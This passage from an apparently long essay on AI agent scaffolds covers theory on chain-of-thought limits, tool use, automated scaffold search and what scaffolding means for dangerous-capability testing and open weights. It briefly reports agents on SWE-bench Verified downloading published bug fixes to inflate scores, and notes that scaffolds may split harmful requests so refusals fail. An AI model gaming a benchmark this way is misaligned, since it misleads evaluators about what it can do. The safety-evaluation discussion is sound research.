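2. No student of fixed depth and polynomial size can decide this for every graph, even if it first writes a chain of thought of *c* log₂(*n* + 1) tokens, rounded up, where *n* is the length of the input and *c* is any constant.

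The proof of the second part works because few short chains are possible. The table of links for the five-node graph has 25 entries. With *c* = 1 and an alphabet of two tokens, the chain has 5 tokens, so there are only 2⁵ = 32 possible chains. For larger graphs, the number of chains grows no faster than a power of the input length. One circuit can therefore test all of them in parallel and accept if any is valid and ends in yes, which adds only two layers of gates. So the student is still in TC⁰ despite its chain of thought. If it could solve route-finding, TC⁰ would contain every problem in NL, contrary to the assumption. The argument fails for long chains because the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length, reaching about 33.5 million at 25 tokens.

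The theorem covers the worst case among graphs of every size. It does not give a size at which any particular model fails, and even a very small network could handle five nodes.

Some procedures can be trained into the weights. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) first train a transformer to write out every step of a calculation, then gradually remove the written steps from the training data until the model answers without them. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity this way, meaning it learns to tell whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Learning this from the answers alone is computationally hard. The result is consistent with the theorem, because parity only requires counting, which TC⁰ circuits can do.

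In their tests on counters that step through 15 to 25 inputs, four-layer networks often learned to answer without writing any steps, but they failed more often on unfamiliar inputs than models that wrote every step. In the runs they plot, accuracy on unfamiliar inputs fell as they removed more steps. Gai and colleagues' student models had the same weakness on the bracket task. An absorbed procedure can therefore score as well as the original on a benchmark and still be less reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

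### Long reasoning and running code

The theorem doesn't apply to current frontier models, because they can write thousands of tokens before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can carry out depth-first search in a number of written steps proportional to the number of nodes plus links. Depth-first search follows one route as far as it can and then backs up. On the five-node graph, the model could write 1, 2, 1, 3, 4, 5, backing up from the dead end at 2. The model can reread this trace at every step, so the trace replaces the scaffold's visited set.

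*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete et al., 2026) extends this to any textbook algorithm. If a program takes *t* steps on an input of length *n*, a transformer can reproduce it in a number of tokens proportional to *t* log²(*n* + *t*). A search scaffold is such a program, so a model that reasons at length could in principle do the scaffold's search itself.

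These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, not that training can find them. Ma and Sojoudi do prove that training can teach a two-layer transformer depth-first search, given carefully chosen examples. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) reports a failure on a harder kind of search. Patel fine-tuned a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters to solve arithmetic puzzles in which symbols stand for unknown digits. A search program solved 71% of the puzzles. The model, trained on written-out searches in eleven formats, never solved more than 7%, and reinforcement learning did not help.

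The model's arithmetic was nearly perfect, but it drew the wrong conclusions from the results. In one line, it worked out that 6 × 4 ends in 4, the digit it was looking for, and then rejected the candidate because "none matches". It had learned to write rejections but not when to reject a candidate. When Patel revealed which symbol stood for which digit, so that no search was necessary, accuracy rose from 3% to 57%. The result may differ from Ma and Sojoudi's partly because a depth-first search can tell from the list of links whether a branch is dead, whereas these puzzles require checking a guess against all the equations together.

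Patel's results come from one researcher and one competition benchmark, with light fine-tuning and a limit of 7,680 tokens per answer. But they suggest which kind of training is more likely to teach a model to do a search itself. On another puzzle, training on traces he wrote himself left the model at about 5%, while training on the model's own successful attempts raised it from 52.6% to 67.8%. The competition's winner instead trained a model to memorise a catalogue of 4,205 candidate solutions and check them.

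Long reasoning is not always reliable in frontier models either. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, asked models to work out a hidden logical formula one term at a time. Each question gives the terms found so far and 32 rows of data, and the model must find the next term. These are the numbers of correct answers from two frontier models, both at high reasoning effort.

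| Terms already known | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts with code ended in server errors. The question contains all the information the task needs, and each calculation is simple. But with 127 known terms, each of which applies to about half the rows, the model has to do around 2,000 of these calculations, and a single mistake can change the data it reasons from.

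In a further test on small Qwen3 models, Koplow and colleagues let them solve one step with code, left the program and its output in the conversation, and then switched off execution. Having the right program did not help these models when they could not run it. They scored 0.4% or less on the next step, no better than guessing, even after three chances to revise.

Running code requires a scaffold, but a minimal one with a single general tool is enough. For the five-node graph, a model with a command line can write the breadth-first search in about a dozen lines. The model now supplies the strategy, and only the execution happens outside it. The theorem therefore supports the gain over no scaffold, but it provides no evidence of a lasting gain for an elaborate scaffold over a minimal one.

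In the experiments on mathematics, however, the nodes stand for stages of reasoning and the links for valid steps between them. A program often has to call a model to judge whether a step is valid, which a plain command line doesn't always allow. With a tool that gives it access to other model sessions, a model can write its own search that uses their judgments, as in Claude Code's dynamic workflows. The theorem applies equally to searches written by models and by engineers, since both are programs outside the weights, so experiments are needed to show whether the models' searches work as well.

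### What no training can supply

Some functions of a scaffold don't depend on how much a network can compute, so a model would still need something outside it to provide them no matter how long a developer trained it. In this table, a function counts as a gain in capability if, with the same model, the system completes tasks that it would fail without that function.

| Function | Why the weights can't supply it | Gain in capability? |
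|---|---|---|
| Live data | Prices, files and websites change after training ends | Yes, when the answer depends on the data |
| Credentials | A password in the weights could leak into any output, and changing it would require more training | Yes for tasks behind a login, but the model gains authority, not skill |
| Permissions | Training can make a forbidden action unlikely, but only something outside the model can block it | No, and they may lower the score |
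| Durable storage | The prompt is the model's only record of earlier calls | Yes, when the work outgrows the context window or spans several sessions |
| Independent checks | A model that reviews its own work can repeat the mistake that it is looking for | Yes, when the check brings in new evidence |

Live data can also inflate a score. Agents on SWE-bench Verified downloaded the published fix for the bug they had to repair, which would not work on a new bug. Access to data is a useful gain in capability only if the same data will be available when people use the system.

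Permissions are a clear example of a scaffold part whose value benchmark scores don't measure. Requiring a user to approve each deletion can only slow an agent down or stop it, but that requirement may determine whether a company lets the agent work on its real files.

Better models can reduce the need for storage without removing it, since a project that runs for months will outgrow any context window. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) makes a related argument about token use. If a tool lets a model read and write stored items for a small, constant number of tokens, some sufficiently large problems fit within a given token budget only with the tool. How much the storage helps can still depend on the model's weights, as with Claude's notes on Pokémon.

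Checks are the hardest to classify, because part of checking is a skill that training can improve. A second session of the same model, reading the work without the first session's history, may notice something the first overlooked, but it has the same weights and probably many of the same blind spots. A test suite, a proof checker or a person who knows what the customer wanted can expose errors with evidence the model did not produce. But even a real tool is not enough if the model designs the comparison badly, as Kimi K3 did with its faulty video.

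## Whether the capability lies in the model or in the system

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never found the next term of a 127-term formula without tools, but always did when it could run code. Whether the model can do this task depends on whether running code counts as part of its ability. Developers who test models for dangerous skills and governments that write rules about AI have to take a position on this. They can attribute the capability to the weights, to the whole system, or to the pairing of a particular model with a particular scaffold.

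### Weights, system or pair

On the first view, the weights hold the capability and a scaffold only draws it out, which researchers call elicitation. The best argument for this view is that changing only the model can greatly change the results. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 solved a much larger share of repair tasks than a small Qwen model did, although the software around them was identical. People judge one another this way too, since an accountant who needs a spreadsheet still knows accounting. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes tests similarly, with different prompting, steering or fine-tuning exposing different fractions of what a model can do.

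Others place the capability in the system, because a model's weights can't act on their own. Zhang and colleagues use control theory to argue that recovering from errors and staying coherent over a long task are properties of the scaffold, since the model depends on it for a record of earlier steps and for any sign of a mistake. That goes too far, because the model still has to respond correctly to an error message, as Kimi K3 did when openJiuwen reported that its image-editing command had hung.

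Scaffolds whose code handles most of a task are better evidence for the system view. In *Grow the Harness, Not the Context*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) started with a program that could call a model and some tools but contained no strategy. After each batch of failures, a second model rewrote the functions that the failed runs had used, and the researchers kept the changes only if success on separate tasks did not fall. On WebArena-Verified, a benchmark of website tasks, the finished program had special routines for shopping, Reddit and map tasks, and called the deployed model only about two to five times per task.

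| Deployed model | Plain tool-calling loop | Scaffold grown from failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.0% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.7% | 45.3% |

A model with 4 billion parameters did as well in the grown scaffold as one with 120 billion, so most of the capability must have been in the code. Each score for that scaffold comes from 50 test tasks and has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The pattern depends on the task. On BrowseComp-Plus, which requires finding and weighing evidence in documents, the grown scaffold scored 49.3% with the largest model and 29.3% with the smallest.

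The third view is that the score depends on how well the model and scaffold fit each other, so neither contributes a fixed amount. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5's scores varied by 27 points between scaffolds, and GPT-6 Astra did best in the scaffold where Claude Opus 5 did worst. Both the ranking of models and the ranking of scaffolds changed, which would not happen if the capability lay in only the weights or only the scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues contrast scaffolds with most advances in AI algorithms, such as faster ways of computing attention, which help nearly every model. They add that if a developer has closely fitted a scaffold to its model, a thief needs both to get the full performance, but a scaffold that works with any model is dangerous to lose on its own.

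### A task that becomes possible next year

Suppose a model fails a task with every scaffold known today. Next year someone writes a new scaffold, and the same weights pass.

If the capability is in the weights, the model could do the task all along and today's testers missed it. This view fits a developer who has published the weights, since nobody can recall the copies and the new scaffold will work with all of them. But it credits the weights with too much unless there is some limit on what a scaffold may contribute, because the new scaffold might contain the solution or send the difficult part to a stronger model. One check is to put a much weaker model in the new scaffold. If it also passes, as the 4-billion-parameter model did on the website tasks, most of the credit belongs to the scaffold.

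Suppose a model fails a test today but passes it next year with better scaffolding. If the capability belongs to the system, it does not exist until next year. This view accurately describes what anyone could do on the day of the first test, which is what a company needs to know when it asks whether an agent can do a job now. But it doesn't help predict what the same model could do with later scaffolding. A developer who publishes weights because no existing system can do something harmful may be releasing the most expensive part of a system that can do it next year.

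If the capability belongs to the model and scaffold together, the model can do the task with the new scaffold and can't with the old ones. This is the most precise description, but it leaves open what to say about a model before anyone has written the scaffold. We can't count every task that the model would pass with some scaffold, because a scaffold could have the answer written into it. A more useful description includes how much skill, time and computation someone would need to find a scaffold with which the model passes. A task is effectively within the model's reach today if one engineer could find that scaffold in an afternoon, and much less so if it would take a large team a year.

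### How a program searches for better scaffolds

Scaffolds are becoming easier to build because models can now write them. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) automated the work engineers do when they watch an agent fail and adjust its scaffold. Their program improves the scaffold without changing the model's weights.

The search starts from a few existing scaffolds. The program runs each one on practice tasks and stores its code, its scores and a full record of each run in a folder. A coding agent, in this case Claude Code with Opus 4.6, then searches these folders, forms a theory of why earlier scaffolds failed and writes new ones. The program tests these on the practice tasks, saves the results and repeats the cycle. A typical search tests about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. Finally, the researchers run the best scaffolds on test tasks that the coding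 agent never saw.

Access to the full records matters most. In a text-classification experiment, the median scaffold the agent wrote scored 50.0% with that access, 34.6% when the agent saw only code and scores, and 34.9% when it also saw summaries.

On 200 Olympiad-level mathematics problems, a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems raised five models' scores by an average of 4.7 points compared with no lookup. The search that produced the scaffold used only one of the five models, GPT-OSS-20B, so the gain did not depend on a close fit to one model. The gain relied on a library of over 500,000 solved problems, which supplied knowledge from outside the models' weights.

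On Terminal-Bench 2, Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% in the new scaffold, against 62.9% and 74.7% in the two scaffolds from which the search started. The new scaffold beat the better of those two by 1.7 points with Opus 4.6 and by 3.9 points with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. However, Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, so part of each gain may be due to luck or adaptation to those tasks. They checked the new scaffolds for task-specific text, but that would not catch every kind of overfitting.

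They also think the method only became practical around early 2026, when coding agents improved. So next year's models may well write next year's scaffolds, even for this year's weights. A model could also write its own scaffold. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that was about as accurate on the same classification task after it was trained to edit its own scaffold, without help from a stronger model. The weights view is more convincing when a model can write the scaffold it needs, because only access and execution remain outside the weights.

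### More reliable, or able to do more

A better scaffold can raise a score by making a model succeed more often on tasks that it already solves occasionally, or by making it solve tasks that it never solved before. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, call the first effect elicitation and the second expansion. They tell them apart with pass@k, which they calculate from many recorded attempts at each task:

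pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)]

Here *n* is the number of recorded attempts at a task, *c* is the number that succeeded, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If a model solves a task in 4 of 64 attempts, pass@1 is about 6%, pass@16 is 69% and pass@64 is 100%. A scaffold that raises the 4 successes to 40 increases pass@1 from about 6% to about 63%, but pass@64 stays at 100%.

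The researchers used Meta-Harness to have Claude Opus 5 write new scaffolds, and compared each with the original. They also ran a stronger system in the original scaffold, with either a larger model or more reasoning effort. These are the results on 100 cases from LawBench, where the model has to name the criminal charges that fit a case description.

| Model and scaffold | One attempt | 64 attempts |
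|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, original | 18.86% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, optimised | 44.00% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, original | 27.95% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, optimised | 38.66% | 59% |

With one attempt, the small model in its optimised scaffold beat the large model in the original scaffold by 16.05 points. The large model took the lead at 11 attempts and was 4 points ahead at 64. About 21 of the small model's 25 points of improvement came from cases it had already solved at least once in the original scaffold. It solved seven cases it had never solved before and failed four it had previously solved, so nearly all of the gain came from eliciting capability the model already had.

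With one attempt, the large model gained 10.7 points, less than half as much as the small one. Its odds of success rose by a factor of 1.6, compared with 3.4 for the small model. A shrinking scaffolding gain would produce this pattern, but the two models differ in size and belong to the same generation.

The result was similar on hard questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from more than one document. After 128 attempts, Qwen3-8B had solved 70.7% of the hard questions in the original scaffold and 70.7 to 73.2% in the optimised ones, while Qwen3-32B had solved 78.0% in the original. These percentages match 29, 30 and 32 questions out of 41, so the gap is two or three questions. But the small model did not match the larger one on hard questions in any of the 40 scaffolds from one search, at any number of attempts. When the researchers repeated the search with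 more hard questions, the small model's score at one attempt rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model's 59.5%, but the share it solved at least once stayed at 73.2%.

One HotpotQA question shows that expansion also happens. Answering it required information about George Litto, who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold made two searches, and the second only restated the question, so Litto's page never came up in 128 attempts. The optimised scaffold instead used its second search to look up the name it had just identified. It reached the page in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

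This is a small version of the test case, because the same weights went from no successes to near-certain success. The model could evidently read and use the page, which supports the view that the capability lies in the model, but no number of attempts in the original scaffold would have revealed that. The original scaffold also fixed the sequence of searches in advance. A model that could write its own queries in a minimal scaffold might have found the page unaided, so the example does not show that an elaborate scaffold was necessary.

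The coverage gain was larger on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone and web apps and the original scaffold was a plain ReAct loop. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B solved 82.5% of the hard tasks after 128 attempts in that loop, and 88.9 to 92.1% in the optimised scaffolds. At high effort, it also reached 92.1% in the plain loop. The new scaffolds expanded what the medium-effort model could do, but raising the reasoning effort did so at least as much.

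All of these models are small by 2026 standards, and a far stronger model wrote their scaffolds. The best frontier models have no stronger model to write theirs, so the gains may not carry over to them. The optimised scaffolds also contained assumptions about particular tasks. When Kim, Seo and colleagues moved the classification scaffold to three new datasets, its success rate within 64 attempts was 6 to 11 points lower than the original's. One cause was a template that allowed several answers, which suits criminal charges but not the new dataset of bank customers' queries, which accepts only one.

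Pass@64 matters more than pass@1 when someone can recognise a successful attempt. A lawyer with 64 different lists of charges doesn't know which is right, so pass@1 matters more. Someone trying to break into a computer knows at once when an attempt has worked and may be able to try thousands of times. For risks of this kind, a scaffold that only makes success more frequent adds less danger than its gain in pass@1 suggests, and a test with one attempt per task understates what the model can do.

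### If scaffolding gains shrink

If elaborate scaffolds keep losing their advantage, safety testing becomes simpler. A developer could run a new model in a plain loop with a command line and see nearly the best performance any later scaffold could get from it. Testers could spend their budget on harder tasks and more attempts instead of on building scaffolds.

If the capability lies in the model, publishing the weights would be much the same as publishing the agent, because anyone can write a hundred-line loop. Keeping the native scaffold secret would protect little. Rules that cover the few companies able to train large models would also cover most of the risk, since the models would have learned the skill in those companies' training runs.

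This holds only if the plain loop gives the model the access it needs and keeps everything the model was trained to use. A tester who ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 only in the Standard scaffold, which did not keep the model's earlier reasoning, would have badly underestimated the model, even if planners and reviewers had become useless.

### If they persist

If engineers keep finding scaffolds that add a lot, every test result is a lower bound on what the model could do with later software. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) made this argument before most current agents existed. The paper reviewed ways of improving a finished model: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the argument covers more than scaffolds.

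To compare these methods, they estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with 1 unit of computation does as well with a new tool as a plain model trained with 5, the tool has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5. Most of the methods they could measure had a gain above 5 and some above 20, while any fine-tuning typically used under 1% as much computation as the original training. In one estimate for a scaffold, GPT-3.5 in LATS, which searches a tree of possible actions, beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt on short programming problems. They estimated that GPT-4's training used about ten times as much computation as GPT-3.5's, so the gain was above 10, but each answer took about 80 times as much computation.

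Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the papers they used may have picked benchmarks that favored the method being tested. They also point out that the measure breaks down for agents, because a model without a scaffold can't do the tasks at all, and suggest comparing two agent designs instead. So their figures are weak evidence about the scaffolding gain as defined here. Their advice on testing has held up better than their estimates. They recommend that testers use the best enhancements available, treat the result as a minimum, and add a safety buffer by triggering protective measures at a score below the dangerous level.

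The size of the buffer depends on how much later scaffolds will add. Opus 4.6's odds of success on Terminal-Bench 2 were nearly twice as high with Meta-Harness's final scaffold as with Terminus 2, one of its two starting scaffolds. If a developer considers a model dangerous when it completes half of a set of tasks, and expects later scaffolds to double the model's odds of success, the warning threshold should be one third. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which Davidson and colleagues cite as an example, was more cautious. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the evaluation threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks.

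Nobody has a reliable way to choose the factor. A later attempt, *forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, concluded that the data were insufficient and that researchers needed to run experiments on how well enhancements combine. Developers have not explained their choices well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 25% on how it accounts for such improvements, and asked for more detail on which enhancements the developer had tried and how it had forecast others. The paper adds that reasoning models make the problem harder, because a user can often improve them by paying for more computation.

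Persistent scaffolding gains also weaken rules that apply only to large training runs. Davidson and colleagues note that very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, while many more can afford to enhance one. A regulator that tracks purchases of AI chips would not notice someone writing a scaffold. A developer that keeps its weights private can still monitor customers' use of the model and cut off risky uses, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights.

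### Testing models and testing deployed systems

The strongest reason to test models is that there are far fewer models than systems built on them. One model may run inside thousands of products, most of which do not exist when its developer decides whether to release it. Testing at that stage can still prevent harm, and regulators can identify the company responsible for it. Testers who want to know which developer has made progress also need to separate the model's contribution from the rest of the system's, as Zhang and colleagues argue, even though users always use the two together.

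The case for testing deployed systems is that the same model can be harmless in a chat window and dangerous with access to a company's payment system. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, therefore defines a capability as an action that the system can carry out on its own with its tools and resources, such as running code or changing documents. An organisation can then apply stricter controls to systems that can do more.

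Some safeguards exist only in the system. For example, *From Craft to Constitution* (2025) says that software outside the model has to enforce spending limits and permissions. A test of the model alone would miss both these safeguards and any faults in them. Safety scores may also change with the scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that scaffolds that lose information will break up a harmful request so that the model refuses only some versions of it. It has not yet tested this for weapons or cyberattacks, and calls doing so its highest priority.

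Gundlach and colleagues suggest choosing the test by its purpose. To learn how an agent will perform in normal use, a tester runs it in the scaffold that people will actually use. To learn the most that a model can do, the tester runs it in several scaffolds, takes the best score, and then retests the winner on fresh tasks, because picking the best score favors lucky runs. Developers need the second test before publishing weights, since the people who download them will choose their own scaffolds. The first test suits a hospital or bank that controls which software its staff use, but it has to be repeated when either the model or the scaffold changes.

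### Disclosing the scaffold

Either sort of test is hard to interpret if nobody knows which scaffold produced the score. Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a "Harness Card" listing the step and task budgets, the tools, how the scaffold selects and compresses context, its rules for retrying, what it records, how it checks results, and which actions need permission. Researchers comparing models would then either use one published scaffold for all of them or vary the scaffold deliberately and report the effect.

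Their experiment on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks gives two reasons for this. Moving from their minimal scaffold to their fullest one, which adds self-checks, error detection and the ability to return to an earlier state, raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the scores of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by 8.5 points each. The ranking of the models also changed, with GPT-5.4 first in the minimal scaffold, Kimi K2.6 in the middle one and GLM-5.1 in the fullest. The researchers compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds and found that the order reversed in six of the nine comparisons.

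The six reversals are weaker evidence than they appear. Six is the most that three models and three scaffolds can produce, but it would occur nearly half the time if the models were equally good and their order were random. Some of the leads were half a point, or one attempt in 200. The gains from the fuller scaffolds are more convincing because all three models improved at each step.

Disclosure would not stop a developer from trying twenty scaffolds and publishing only the highest score, and Zhang and colleagues concede that it may not prevent such selection. Reporting how many scaffolds the developer tried would help. If scaffolds remain valuable, disclosure also conflicts with security. Gundlach and colleagues argue that protecting scaffolds may be as important as protecting weights, and mention that Claude Code's scaffold has already leaked by accident. A card that describes budgets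 and tools reveals less than the code does, but other researchers can't reproduce a score from it. For the most dangerous skills, the developer could publish the card and let an outside evaluator run the unreleased scaffold.
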